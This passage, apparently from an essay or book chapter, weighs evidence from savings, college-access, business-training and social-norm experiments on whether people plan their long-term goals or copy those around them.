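Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 15% of Danes were active savers, who responded to the subsidy mainly by moving money between accounts, and that the other 85% were passive. The active savers were wealthier and more financially sophisticated. They also more often offset a change in their employer's contribution, as someone with a savings target should.

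The Danish figures show that few people adjusted their saving to keep it on course when their circumstances changed, and a long plan depends mostly on such adjustments. But the figures are not a count of planners. A person who has checked that her pension is adequate can sensibly ignore a change in the tax rules, and an active saver's skill may come from an accountant or from parents who talked about tax at dinner.

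Inertia is also different from copying. Employees who keep a default are accepting an arrangement their employer made, and they may not know what their colleagues do. Better evidence of social influence comes from an American university where Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez (2003) offered some staff $20 to attend a benefits information fair. Attendance also tripled among colleagues in the same departments who had received no offer. In the following months, these colleagues joined the retirement plan almost as often as the people who had received the offer, and both groups joined more often than staff in departments where nobody received it. Many people apparently started saving because of an offer made to their colleagues.

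### Choosing a college

Schmied's school leaver faces a harder problem than the new employee, because there are hundreds of colleges and the price isn't clear until late. American colleges charge poorer students less than the advertised price, but a student usually finds out how much less only after applying, being offered a place and completing long forms about family income.

Susan Dynarski and colleagues (2021) tested whether this deterred students. Their study included about 4,000 high-achieving students from low-income families in Michigan. Those in randomly chosen schools received a letter promising four years of free tuition at the University of Michigan if it admitted them, without having to fill in forms to prove their need. The promise added little money, because these students could already expect grants of about the same size.

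| | With the letter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the university | 68% | 26% |
| Enrolled there | 27% | 12% |

About a quarter of the extra students would otherwise not have gone to college at all.

It is tempting to conclude that the pupils hadn't been planning, since a letter changed where they would spend four years. But a planner would have changed course too. In simplified form, she would apply only if:

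chance of a place × chance of being able to afford it × value of going > effort of applying

Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting a place and a 20% chance of being able to afford it. Going is worth 20 points to her, and applying takes 3 points of effort. The left side is 2, so she doesn't apply. The letter raises her chance of being able to afford it to 100% and the left side to 10, so she applies. She used the same method both times, with different facts.

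Schmied could argue that pupils may have taken the letter as a sign that people like them go to the university, since it came from the most prestigious public university in the state and addressed them by name. A later trial makes this less likely to be the main reason for the letter's effect. Elizabeth Burland and colleagues (2023) compared the guarantee with an offer of free tuition from the same university that required pupils to prove their need first. The second offer must have been nearly as flattering, but it raised applications much less and had no effect on enrolment. The pupils seem to have cared about whether they could count on the money.

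Information alone has done little. The College Board, which runs the main American admissions test, sent guidance on choosing and applying to colleges to a random share of about 785,000 low- and middle-income students. Oded Gurantz and colleagues (2021) found almost no change in where these students enrolled.

Help with paperwork has done more than information and advice alone. Eric Bettinger and colleagues (2012) had tax preparers offer some low-income families help with the application for student aid. This took about ten minutes because the tax return already contained most of the answers. Within three years, 36% of the school leavers in these families had completed two years of college, compared with 28% of the others. Families who got only an estimate of the aid and advice to apply did no better than families who got neither.

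So some families missed out on two years of college for lack of a few minutes' effort on a form. A planner who understood what was at stake would have filled it in, unless she thought she would make a mistake. In this case it is hard to separate reluctance to make the effort from a lack of planning, because someone who had planned the whole route to college would have known how much depended on the form.

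In all of these trials, students still had people around them whom they might copy. The trials show that students respond to the price and difficulty of a route, but not why they were looking at colleges in the first place.

### Teaching people to plan

If people lack useful procedures but could use them, teaching them the procedures should improve their results. Francisco Campos and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,500 owners of small businesses in Lomé, the capital of Togo. They assigned 500 to a conventional business course on subjects such as accounting and marketing, 500 to a course in what psychologists call personal initiative, and 500 to no course. Both courses took 36 hours, and trainers then visited the owners who had been assigned to them every month for four months.

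The initiative course taught people to look for opportunities before competitors did, set goals, plan for obstacles and seek out feedback. Over more than two years, owners who took it made 30% more profit than owners with no training. Owners who took the conventional course made 11% more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Owners with initiative training also introduced more new products.

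These owners had been in business for at least a year and had good reason to want higher profits, yet most evidently hadn't been doing everything the course recommended. That counts against the idea that people automatically apply a complete planning procedure to whatever they want. We would also expect it from Salamon's list of neglected steps.

The effect doesn't always last. Diego Ubfal and colleagues (2022) tested similar training in a trial with 945 entrepreneurs in Jamaica. The trained owners' businesses did better at first, mainly those run by men, but the improvement had disappeared a year later. By then, the trained owners were also no longer using the practices they had been taught more than other owners were. They did still persevere longer after a setback in a test with money at stake. When people drop a procedure within a year, it seems more like a routine they followed for a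 while than a capacity they gained.

Another group of trials taught a narrower skill. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) gave ten training sessions to the founders of 116 Italian start-ups. All of them learned how to get feedback from the market. Half also learned to treat their business idea as a theory, which meant stating what would have to be true for it to work, choosing a test that could prove it wrong, and deciding in advance what result would count as failure.

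Suppose a founder believes restaurants will pay for an app that predicts how many diners will come. Without the extra training, she might show it to ten restaurant owners and be encouraged when seven say they like it. With the training, she would notice that liking an app isn't the same as paying for it, ask each owner for a deposit, and decide beforehand to drop the idea if fewer than three agree.

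Over about a year, the founders with the extra training earned more revenue and more often switched to a different idea. Many of the firms were still at an early stage, so the revenue result is less certain than the change in behaviour. In 2024 Camuffo and colleagues reported four trials, including the original, with 759 firms in total. Trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to change it once or twice, rather than never or many times.

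Camuffo's comparison group matters to the debate about agency because its founders were ambitious, wanted to succeed, and had learned to collect feedback, but left to themselves they used it less well than the other group. They lacked a way to decide what the feedback meant.

Schmied can easily explain all of this, since trainers passed on behaviours that had worked for others and founders adopted them. The middle view explains it at least as well. A trainer can't tell a founder which assumption her idea depends on, so the founder has to apply a general method to facts the trainer has never seen. Someone who thinks people are born with a capacity to plan can add that 36 hours is very little time to build one, and that the courses probably directed an existing capacity at the right questions. The trials can't distinguish between these views, because they measured how the businesses did and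 not, for example, whether the owners in Lomé also got better at saving for a child's schooling.

### Plans that other people disapprove of

People who pursue a goal for years against the norms around them are a harder case for Schmied. In the 1880s the University of Warsaw didn't admit women. Maria Skłodowska, later Marie Curie, made an agreement with her sister Bronisława. Maria would work as a governess and send money while Bronisława studied medicine in Paris, and Bronisława would then support her. Maria kept to the plan through years of work she disliked, and left for Paris in 1891, about six years after they made the agreement.

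But her surroundings also helped her. Both her parents were teachers, and in Warsaw she attended a secret university that taught women. In defying the Russian authorities, she was following the norms of educated Polish families. Stories like hers also survive because the plan worked, and a governess who sent money to Paris for six years but never got away would be unlikely to have a biography.

People can also copy others they have never met. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) studied the spread of a Brazilian television network whose soap operas showed much smaller families than most viewers had. As its signal reached new areas, women there began to have fewer children. An observer there might have admired a woman for limiting her family against local custom, without knowing that she was following an example she saw on television every evening.

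Researchers can get beyond such stories by comparing what similar people choose in private and in front of others. Leonardo Bursztyn and Robert Jensen (2015) offered pupils in Los Angeles a free prep course for the college admissions test. The sign-up forms differed only in whether they said classmates would or wouldn't learn the pupil's decision. In ordinary classes, 72% signed up when the choice was private and 61% when it was public. In advanced classes, publicity made no difference. Among pupils who took some classes of each kind, publicity reduced sign-ups if the offer came during an ordinary class and increased them if it came during an advanced one.

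This is direct evidence that approval affects a decision with long-term consequences. About one pupil in nine wanted the course and gave it up only when classmates would know, so classmates' approval wasn't the source of their goal. The goal may have come from parents or teachers. The 61% who signed up in public weren't necessarily defying anyone, since some may have had friends who approved.

Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, privately thought women should be free to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure. A few months later, about 16% of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the other men's wives. Some couples had apparently been open to this already but held back because they thought others would disapprove.

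Neither result means that the people who conformed weren't planning, because disapproval is a real consequence that a planner has to weigh along with the wages. A wife who doesn't apply because she expects her husband's family to shun her may have thought further ahead than a neighbour who applies without considering it. Conformity would count against planning only if it continued when people knew that nobody would find out or mind.

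David Quinton and Michael Rutter studied planning more directly, among people whose surroundings gave them little help. In the 1980s they reported on 81 women in England who had spent much of their childhood in children's homes. They counted a woman as having planned her choice of partner if she had known him for at least six months and had moved in with him for a positive reason, rather than to escape a bad home, for example. Women who hadn't planned were much more likely to end up with men who had criminal records, drank heavily or had serious psychiatric problems. Women who had had some success at school were more likely to plan their choice of both work and partner.

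Six months is a low threshold for planning, and the women described their reasons years afterwards, when they knew how things had turned out. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the planners had been offered better choices. But if the link with school is real, it suggests that some girls with few examples at home learned from lessons, sport or exams that their own decisions could change what happened to them. They may have learned this from a teacher or from seeing their own efforts succeed, but the interviews don't show which.

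A better study would record people's plans before the outcomes are known. Researchers could ask several thousand school leavers what they want in ten years' time, how many people they know who have done it, and what steps they plan to take, in order. They would then follow the ones who want something that nobody around them has done. If Schmied is right, most of them should drift towards what their friends are doing within a year or two, and the rest should have found a new group to imitate. If many instead keep the goal, run into obstacles they hadn't planned for and replace the steps that fail, copying would be a poor explanation of how they got there.
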